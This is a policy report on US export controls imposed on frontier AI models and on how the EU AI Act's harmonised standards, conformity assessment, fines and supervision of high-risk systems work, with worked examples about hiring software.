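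The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

### How a request becomes hard to refuse

A legal power can be very effective even when its legality is doubtful. Anthropic complied within hours because, as Spencer Fane's lawyers point out, such orders are backed by criminal penalties. A court case usually takes months, and a company can lose a great deal of business in 18 days. Its customers can lose too, and here they had no notice of the controls and no say in them.

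Suppose OpenAI had considered only lost days when it received the government's request. Agreeing delayed general release by 13 days. If refusing might have led to an 18-day ban, agreeing made sense only if the chance of a ban was above 13/18, or about 72%. But on 26 June Fable 5 was still offline, and nobody outside the government knew how long it would stay that way. If OpenAI had expected a ban to last 60 days, a 22% chance would have been enough. A ban after launch would also have hurt customers who had already built products on the model.

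This reasoning explains why a company might give in, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI did so out of fear. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including caution about the model's hacking ability and a wish to help design the permanent process. The government also reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's treatment is its quarrel with the Pentagon, which had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, publicly celebrated the export controls. If the June order was mainly part of that quarrel, it is weaker evidence of how the government will treat other companies. The request to OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, makes this explanation less convincing, although that request involved no legal order.

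Developers have reason to be cautious whichever explanation is right. As long as Commerce can send another letter, a company that declines a White House request risks a penalty. The request can therefore have nearly the same practical effect as a binding rule, but a regulator normally has to publish a rule first, apply it to competitors as well, and defend it if a company sues.

### Proposed repairs

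The easiest improvement would be to publish the criteria, which the administration could do without Congress. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed both published criteria and independent assessors. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
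- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first, if weaker models really could do the same. A scale like this would give officials and companies a shared basis for argument. But the companies should not be the only ones to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model, since they lose money whenever one is withdrawn.

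Congress could also settle the question of legal authority, but that alone might make things worse. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. If it became law, Commerce would have a firmer basis for another order like the one in June, and companies would lose their best argument against it. They would still need separate rules on the criteria for such orders, the reasons given for them and how to appeal.

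The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, but only with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. The Senate draft from September would likewise let the federal government block unsafe models.

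Anthropic itself wants the government to have this power. Days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, goes further by proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

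Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The objection has some force, because Anthropic can pay for assessors and withstand a 90-day wait far more easily than a new competitor can, and a law written around the largest developers' practices could keep others out. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the duties only above a high threshold of capability or revenue, as California does with revenue. But the current arrangement also favours large companies, which have read the government's framework while most of their smaller competitors have not.

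## How the EU turns legal requirements into harmonised standards

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, but most of the standards that explain how to meet them are unfinished. By December 2026 companies had only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, and the EU had postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, partly because the other standards were late.

### Results in the law, methods in the standards

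The AI Act borrows its approach from EU product law, including the rules on toys. A toy for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on. The law does not define "small enough", but a European standard treats a part as too small if it fits entirely inside a test cylinder of fixed dimensions. A toymaker may use another test, but the cylinder is cheap and the authorities already accept it.

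The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 14, for instance, requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use, but it does not specify what a recruiter using a hiring system should see before rejecting an applicant. A standard can supply such details, and a committee can revise them without amending the law.

Turning legal requirements into standards is harder for AI than for toys because discrimination has no equivalent of the cylinder used to test whether a toy part is small enough to choke a child. Whether a hiring tool treats people fairly depends on the job, the applicants and the definition of fairness, which experts still dispute.

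### What the Commission asked for

The process starts with a *standardisation request* from the European Commission, which the standards bodies may refuse. CEN and CENELEC accepted the first request for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, while legislators were still rewriting the requirements that the standards would support. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request with one that matched the final Act and kept the same ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements).

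The request also limits what the standards may contain:

- Where possible, they must include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", so that an assessor can tell whether a company has followed them.
- They must reflect the "state of the art", which the request defines as accepted good practice. Methods that are still experimental need not appear.
- The accuracy standard must make providers choose, declare and reliably measure their accuracy metrics. It should set metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified".
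- An annex to each standard, called Annex Z, must match its clauses to the articles of the Act and list any relevant requirements that it does not fully cover.
- A standard that merely refers to another standard cannot claim to cover the legal requirements that the other one addresses.

The second point could matter a great deal in a field as young as AI evaluation. If a government institute developed a much better test for some failure, the harmonised standard could reasonably leave the test out until enough companies had adopted it.

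### From draft to Official Journal

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts in working groups. Its unfinished projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). European Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems early, but the Commission says they do not take part in the drafting.

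Each draft then goes to a *public enquiry*, which national standards organisations run in their own countries, according to a JTC 21 presentation to the Council of the EU. Any interested party can comment. The enquiry for EN 18286 began on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The committee deals with the comments, and the national organisations normally hold a formal vote on the finished text.

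The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Their members in 34 countries must give a European standard the status of a national standard without changing it. This applies to the United Kingdom's member too, although the AI Act is not British law.

At this point the standard still had no special legal effect. The Commission first had to check whether it met the request and accurately reflected the Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that, if it is satisfied, it adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal. It did this for EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the legal effect to 14 October 2026, about three months after adoption. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es'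 *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

EN 18286 is the first AI standard to get through the whole process, so it offers the best evidence of what the others will do for a company. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything," but that overstates its effect, because the standard covers one subject out of ten and supports duties that do not apply until December 2027.

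### One duty, followed through EN 18286

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a *quality management system*, which means written policies and procedures for keeping their products within the law. It must include "a strategy for regulatory compliance" that covers conformity assessment and how the provider manages changes to its AI system. The Act gives little further detail about this strategy.

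The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives much more. (The final version may differ in places.) Suppose a company sells software for sorting job applications. Under the draft, it would:

1. work out which legal requirements its software must meet, and review them systematically
2. decide which of its AI systems the quality management system covers
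3. write a strategy for meeting the requirements on quality management, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and data management, as well as the Act's essential requirements
4. choose a way to meet each essential requirement.

The essential requirements fall into seven groups: risk management; data; technical documentation; record-keeping; information for users; human oversight; and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each group, a company can use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a "common specification" written by the Commission, another standard, its own technical solution, or a combination of these.

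The result is a document that an auditor can check. To address human oversight, the company might write that recruiters see the main reasons for each ranking and can overrule it. It might also name the manager responsible and attach the results of a trial in which recruiters tried to spot deliberately wrong rankings. The auditor can ask whether the trial took place and what the company did about the results.

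Suppose the recruiters caught only 30% of the wrong rankings. A company with a good quality management system would record this and respond to it. But whether 30% is good enough depends on Article 14, which covers human oversight. The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 does not extend to the oversight itself, so a company could have excellent procedures and still sell a system that breaks the Act.

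The company could not currently choose a harmonised standard for any of the seven groups, because the only one the Commission has cited, EN 18286, covers none of them. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications either, so the whole strategy would have to rely on other standards and the company's own solutions.

The presumption has other limits. CMS explains that it depends on the standard's mandatory clauses, the ones that use the word "shall". The draft also has an annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system might affect, but that annex is "informative", meaning advisory. The presumption also concerns only the AI Act, so a well-documented hiring tool can still break employment law if it discriminates.

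The presumption of conformity may not cover Article 17. Article 40 of the Act grants it for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard would "hopefully" bring a presumption for Article 17. The AI Omnibus has since added a sentence to Article 40 that mentions a presumption of conformity for both sections, so legislators evidently thought one was possible. Authorities will probably accept a presumption for Article 17, but a court may have to decide.

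### Taking another route

A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then describe in detail in its technical documentation how it met the essential requirements, and be ready to defend its solutions to the authorities. A company that makes a biometric system, such as facial recognition, will also need an outside assessor if it does not fully apply the relevant standards.

Some companies have good reasons to take this route. The draft of EN 18286 gives the example of a firm that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own technical method from a detailed study of the risks. A standard for all high-risk AI might include very little about how elderly people fall in bathrooms. The firm may know far more about this than any committee, and the Act allows it to apply that knowledge.

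Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications* as a fallback. These are technical rules that it adopts itself after a committee of member states has voted on them. The Commission may do this if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss its deadline, depart from its terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and no prospect of one within a reasonable time.

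Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, so the Commission could argue that Article 41 entitles it to write its own specifications. But the article applies only if no standards are expected within a reasonable time, and the committee keeps promising that its drafts are nearly ready. Writing specifications would also require many of the specialists already working on the standards, so trying to replace the standards might have delayed them further.

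### Why ISO standards did not fit

ISO and IEC had already published several AI standards, and adopting them would have saved a lot of work. European standards bodies often adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers this when the content fits. For the AI Act, its 2025 request allows adoption only if the international standard is consistent with the Act's definitions, aims and requirements.

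The main mismatch is in how ISO and the AI Act define risk. ISO's general guidance defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are usually those of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and mainly addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 women a year and none of them finds out why. The harm to the women is large, but the expected cost to the company is close to zero, since nobody sues and its customers are happy. A company that ranked risks by their effect on its own objectives could put this one near the bottom, but under the Act's definition it would have to go near the top. The difference is smaller in practice than this example suggests, because ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to assess effects on individuals,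 though it leaves them a lot of freedom in how they respond.

The word "quality" raises a similar problem. In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as meeting the AI Act's requirements, including the protection of fundamental rights. The difference matters for hiring software because the customer is the employer, who may be satisfied with a tool that treats applicants badly.

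By September 2024, JTC 21 had decided to keep control of two key standards rather than develop them jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). This made it easier to follow the Act closely, but gave European experts more to write and presumably slowed them down. Companies that already use ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 will not have to start again, because the draft of EN 18286 has annexes that match its clauses to those standards.

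### What is still missing

The table combines the Commission's ten subjects with two lists from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject requested | Article of the AI Act | Main standard or draft | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284, and prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
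| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | A draft once numbered prEN 18229-2, and prEN 18281 on computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | The same former prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Published, and cited in October 2026 |
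| Conformity assessment | 43 | A separate draft | In development |

"In development" can mean anything from an early draft to a text close to a vote. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together, though StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says this overview will bring no presumption of conformity. In 2026 the committee finished a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but that is not one of the ten subjects.

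The unfinished standards also affect EN 18286, the finished one. Its October 2025 draft took its definitions of harm, risk, severity and fundamental rights from the risk-management standard, prEN 18228, which was then only a working draft. If JTC 21 changes those definitions while finishing prEN 18228, it may have to revise EN 18286 to match. The Commission asked for a single system of standards with common terms, which makes it difficult to complete one standard long before the others.

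### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The first request set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays, and the second request moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, 69 days after the Commission signed that request. It also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work plan and asked for progress reports every three months, so the first report would be due after the deadline. It seems unlikely that anyone expected them to finish on time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed both dates.

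In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

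Experts outside the small group had reason to object. Normally, they would argue over a text in their working group until most of them could accept it. Under the new procedure, the working groups receive a nearly finished draft for "information and final comments". By then the small group has settled the hardest questions, and anyone who wants to reopen one will seem to be causing further delay.

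Another problem with skipping the vote is that comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. Suppose a patients' group points out during the enquiry that a test in the draft misses a serious type of error, but the national bodies still approve the draft. CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the mistake in it, and companies could rely on it until the revision appeared. The Commission could refuse to cite the flawed standard, but that would lose the time that skipping the vote was supposed to save.

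CEN-CENELEC answered that the measure was temporary, that working groups would still see every draft, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that work on the next version would begin immediately after publication. These safeguards are real, but a company that has built its procedures around the first version will not be eager for a second one a year later.

CEN does not seem to have used the shortcut for EN 18286, since its record shows a formal vote. By 21 October 2026, three weeks into the target quarter, EN 18286 was the only requested standard that CEN and CENELEC had published. Standards on the other nine subjects were very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year.

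The Commission has since proposed changes to the whole European standards system that would make it faster and give smaller companies better representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission is also under pressure to make the process more open, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows. Greater openness can slow the process, because every extra round of consultation takes time.

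### How late standards postponed the law

The high-risk rules never legally depended on JTC 21 producing any standards. The AI Act as passed in 2024 set fixed start dates of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The draft of EN 18286 also states that companies can assess their compliance with the essential requirements "even in the absence of harmonized standards".

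Many companies had been waiting for the standards. Without them, each company would have had to decide for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, pay for lawyers and tests to support that decision, and perhaps repeat the work when the standard appeared. Authorities and outside assessors would have had no common reference, so a system that satisfied one country's officials might have failed in another. These problems became more pressing as August 2026 approached, and they gave legislators a reason to move the date.

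The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus would have started the high-risk rules some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case it never did. That would have made the start of a binding law depend formally on the completion of voluntary documents. The final text instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months.

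Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the regulation on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The European Union published the regulation in the Official Journal on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, only six days before the original deadline for listed uses. Until then, a cautious company had to prepare for the original deadline, even though most people expected it to change.

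Under the text of the Omnibus in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI product that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Some companies can therefore meet those requirements without the cybersecurity standard, which is late. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's other product laws together, even though JTC 21 has not finished the first set.

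### Whether the EU should have waited

The extra compliance burden described in the Omnibus recitals would probably have fallen hardest on small companies, because a large company can pay specialists to interpret the Act while a start-up may have one lawyer or none. Applying the rules on time might also have done little for the public. If the authorities were not ready to enforce them, careful companies would have taken on the extra work while careless ones ignored the rules.

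The strongest reason for keeping the date was that the people the Act protects, such as job applicants, patients and borrowers, did not cause the delay but must wait longer for protection. Some will wait longer still, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A later start probably leaves more systems exempt.

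Postponement also creates a bad incentive. Companies send many of the experts who write the standards, and some of those companies benefit if the rules start later. Even if nobody stalls deliberately, companies have less reason to lend their best engineers to the committee or to compromise quickly if late standards lead to later rules. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have meanwhile spent money that their competitors could put off spending.

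The case for delaying the accuracy and robustness requirements is strong, because a company can hardly know how accurate or robust a system must be without an agreed way to measure it. The case is much weaker for duties that companies can meet without a European standard, such as keeping logs, writing clear instructions and making someone responsible for serious incidents. The EU could have started those duties in August 2026, perhaps with lenient enforcement in the first year, and postponed only the ones that depended on technical standards. That would have made the law more complicated, but it would have given people some protection sooner and shown authorities where companies were struggling.

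The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, which could easily happen. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to the day its citation took effect. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, and companies would then have no time to apply it before the rules began. Skipping the formal vote would probably save no more than a few months. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will have to extend or replace it if the drafts are unfinished by then.

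Companies know that legislators could postpone the rules again. Those that expect another delay have less reason to prepare, and if enough companies are unprepared in late 2027, they will have a good argument for a further delay.

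## How compliance of high-risk systems is checked and enforced

The AI Act lets companies that make hiring software, exam-scoring tools and credit-rating systems check their own products before selling them. Public authorities mostly get involved later, when somebody complains or something goes wrong. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, the best evidence of how authorities will supervise AI systems comes from the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring.

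### From finished product to sale

Once the rules apply, a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants will have to put together a technical file before selling the tool. The file describes what the tool is for, how the company built and tested it, which data it was trained on, how accurate it is for different groups of people, and which standards the company followed. Authorities can demand the file for ten years after the tool goes on sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to provide.

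For hiring software, the company then carries out the conformity assessment alone. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical file with the legal requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool as the file describes. It does not have to send the results to anyone.

Next, the company signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the tool complies. It also adds the CE marking, the same letters found on toys and kettles. Software can display the marking on screen. If an outside assessor took part, the assessor's identification number appears beside the letters, but the hiring tool will have no number. A buyer could easily mistake the marking for official approval, when here it only means that the company considers its own product compliant.

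Finally, the company enters itself and the tool in an EU database that anyone can search. Public authorities that use such a tool must register too, but private employers need not. A job applicant can therefore look up the tool, but the database usually won't show which employers use it. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use the tool.

AI products change often, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes that the company planned and described in its original file do not count as substantial, so it has good reason to describe as many future changes as it can.

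### When an outsider must do the checking

A *notified body* is an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated to assess products. The provider chooses and pays the notified body. The notified body can demand the data used to train and test the system, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. Where the law requires its certificate, the provider cannot sell the system without one.

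| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | What harmonised standards change |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, exam scoring or credit rating | The provider | Nothing about who assesses it, though they make the provider's claim easier to defend |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider or a notified body | The provider may assess itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications |
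| Products whose own law allows self-assessment to makers that follow standards, such as toys | The maker or a notified body | The maker may assess itself only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements |
| Products whose own law always requires a notified body, such as many medical devices | A notified body | The outside assessment remains compulsory |

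For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

Article 43(3), which the AI Omnibus rewrote in 2026, sets the condition for toys and similar products. Suppose a company makes a toy robot that uses AI to avoid trapping children's fingers, and follows every relevant toy standard. Toy law would let the company assess the robot itself. Article 43(3) allows this only if the company has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. EN 18286, still the only AI standard the Commission has cited, covers none of these requirements. If the rules applied today, the company would therefore need a notified body. It would still need one if standards covered every requirement except human oversight.

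The text of the Omnibus published by the Future of Life Institute also says that makers need not choose an outside assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system" if product law does not require one. A toymaker with no AI standards to follow might rely on that sentence to avoid an outside assessment, although the condition about standards seems to require one.

Late standards could therefore create more work for notified bodies just as they are learning to assess AI. The Omnibus is meant to prevent a shortage of notified bodies by letting those that already assess products such as toys and lifts check the AI requirements too, if authorities have confirmed their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin.

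### Monitoring, incidents and orders

After the sale, the company must keep collecting information about how the tool performs. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves companies three months to use them before the rules start. Employers using the tool must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

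The provider's monitoring matters because a single employer may be unable to see that a tool discriminates. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men and 15% of equally qualified women. For an employer with 100 applicants of each sex, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

This standard error is larger than the five-point gap, so the employer could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. If the provider combines the results of 50 such employers, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points and the gap becomes obvious. To look for similar gaps between ethnic groups, the provider may need data that EU privacy law restricts. The Act allows the provider to use such data if no other data will do, but it must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

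Unlawful discrimination can count as a "serious incident", because the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it has established that the tool probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could hide the cause.

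The report goes to a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. The authority can also act on its own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may submit. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that these authorities can obtain documentation, data sets and source code. They may demand source code only when other tests and audits have proved insufficient.

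If the authority finds that the tool breaks the Act and endangers people's rights, it can order the company to correct the tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it within a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the tool in its own country and must tell the other member states. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, every member state has to take similar action.

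### The size of a fine

The Act sets maximum fines in three tiers. The Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* notes that these are upper limits rather than fixed amounts. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. The maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

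If the hiring tool's provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for breaking most of the high-risk rules is €600 million. That is three per cent of its turnover, which applies because it is higher than the fixed sum of €15 million. The table compares this provider with two smaller companies.

| Breach | Maximum for large companies | Turnover of €20 billion | "Small mid-cap" with turnover of €100 million | Small firm with turnover of €10 million |
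|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion | €35 million | €700,000 |
| Most duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €600 million | €3 million | €300,000 |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million | €1 million | €100,000 |

Small firms here have fewer than 250 employees and small mid-caps have fewer than 750, and both must also meet financial limits. In 2026 the Omnibus extended the lower caps on fines to small mid-caps, except for fines for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover could therefore be fined 35% of its turnover for a prohibited practice, while the maximum for the €20 billion company is 7%. Authorities would probably not go that far, because they must keep fines proportionate.

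The lower caps protect small firms from ruin but also weaken their incentive to comply. Suppose compliance costs the €20 billion company €10 million. If it expects the maximum fine, complying is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is above 1.7%. If compliance costs the small firm €200,000 and its maximum fine is €300,000, that chance would have to be above 67%. An order to withdraw the tool may frighten a small firm much more than the fine does, especially if it sells nothing else.

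Member states write their own detailed penalty rules and decide to what extent they can fine public bodies. Article 99 sets the maximum fines but does not directly list the duty to report incidents, so the penalty for a late report may depend on the country.

### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but since the 2026 amendments the AI Office alone has supervised two groups under Article 75. The first is AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. The second is AI systems that are part of an online platform or search engine designated as very large under the EU's Digital Services Act.

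If a start-up builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, the start-up's national authority supervises the tool, but the AI Office supervises any hiring tool that OpenAI itself builds on that model and sells. The AI Office would also supervise a ranking tool built into LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. National authorities generally still supervise the employers that use any of these tools, so a complaint about one unfair rejection could involve two authorities.

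In some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, courts and regulated products, national authorities still supervise systems that a company builds on its own model. If a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment but must assign it to a notified body, which the provider pays.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months, either promising to use its powers or explaining why it will not. Having a single supervisor means that up to 27 national authorities don't each investigate the same few companies and perhaps reach different conclusions. But if the AI Office decides not to act, the national authority cannot take over the case.

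An investigation might go like this:

1. **Information.** The AI Office sends a simple request, which the company may decline, or a formal decision, which it must obey. A misleading answer can bring a fine in either case.
2. **Inspection.** Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They need a court's permission where national law requires it. The AI Office can also order the company to give it access to the AI system and explain how it works.
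3. **Commitments.** The company may offer to change its behaviour, for example by testing its hiring tool for bias every three months. Under Article 75b, the AI Office can make the offer legally binding and close the case.
4. **Decision.** If they reach no such settlement, the AI Office tells the company its preliminary findings and gives it access to the evidence, apart from confidential material. It can then declare a breach, order corrections and impose a fine. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

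Binding commitments can solve a problem quickly, but they may leave the public without a finding on whether the company broke the law. The AI Office must publish the main content of each decision to accept commitments, which should help outsiders notice weak ones. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change, or if the company supplied misleading information. These rules are much stronger than California's, which let a developer replace its safety framework and publish its reasons afterwards.

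The AI Office can also impose *periodic penalty payments*, which add up each day until a company complies. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover. For the €20 billion company, this is

5% × (€20 billion / 365) ≈ €2.7 million a day.

At that rate, the payments would take 219 days to reach €600 million, so a company that expects to lose a great deal by cooperating might hold out for some time. The cap is clumsily worded and could be read literally as allowing 5% of *annual* turnover each day. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant that, since the payments would be €1 billion a day and would equal a year's turnover after 20 days.

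The AI Office has broader fining powers over these systems than Article 99 gives national authorities. It can fine a company up to the 3% cap for breaking any applicable rule, including by reporting an incident late. It can also recover the cost of its investigation from a company that broke the rules. Article 101 covers fines for breaching the separate rules on general-purpose models.

Parts of the enforcement procedure were still in draft in autumn 2026. The AI Office normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposal under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement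 Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This protection matters for hiring tools because an employee or customer of the provider may be the first to notice a problem.

### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, and that the emerging plans often split market surveillance among several bodies. According to a Future of Life Institute survey, nine of the 27 countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies, by 17 June 2026. Twelve had made partial progress, including Germany and France, where the necessary laws were still drafts. Six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria,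 Croatia, Estonia and Greece. The position has probably improved since, as Poland's law had already passed the lower house of parliament.

The European Commission's list of national contact points is a poor measure of readiness. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) reported that the list had only eight entries in March, three of which were still awaiting final approval when the Commission listed them. The list left out Denmark and Finland, although their laws naming their authorities were already in force.

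It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The six countries without any authority in June could not have designated one. Companies there can still get a certificate from a notified body in another member state, but too few notified bodies across the EU would mean long queues for everyone.

Enforcement of the bans has started slowly. Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first checks on prohibited practices, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). In November, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and the bans at an AI Board meeting, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine for a prohibited practice by early December, 22 months after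 the first bans took effect. Authorities could not impose such fines until August 2025, and many countries had no body to do so.

The newest ban, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes a complaint tool for systems under the AI Office. That day the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Its guidelines on what the new ban covers were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027, so companies must obey the ban before the guidelines are final.

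### Where enforcement could fail

Self-assessment is the weakest part of the system for hiring tools. The company has a financial interest in passing its own product, and without harmonised standards it also has to decide what counts as passing. It may also decide that its product is not high-risk, because the Act exempts some tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. A tool that profiles people, as applicant-ranking software normally does, cannot use that exemption, but a company might claim it anyway by describing the ranking as "organising applications" and hope to avoid scrutiny.

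Outside assessment of every hiring tool would be expensive, and there may be too few qualified assessors. Authorities could more cheaply pick tools at random from the EU database and demand their technical files. They will already have the power to do this, and even a few dozen checks a year would give companies a reason to keep accurate files. Random checks would miss companies that never register, so authorities would still need complaints and their own searches to find them.

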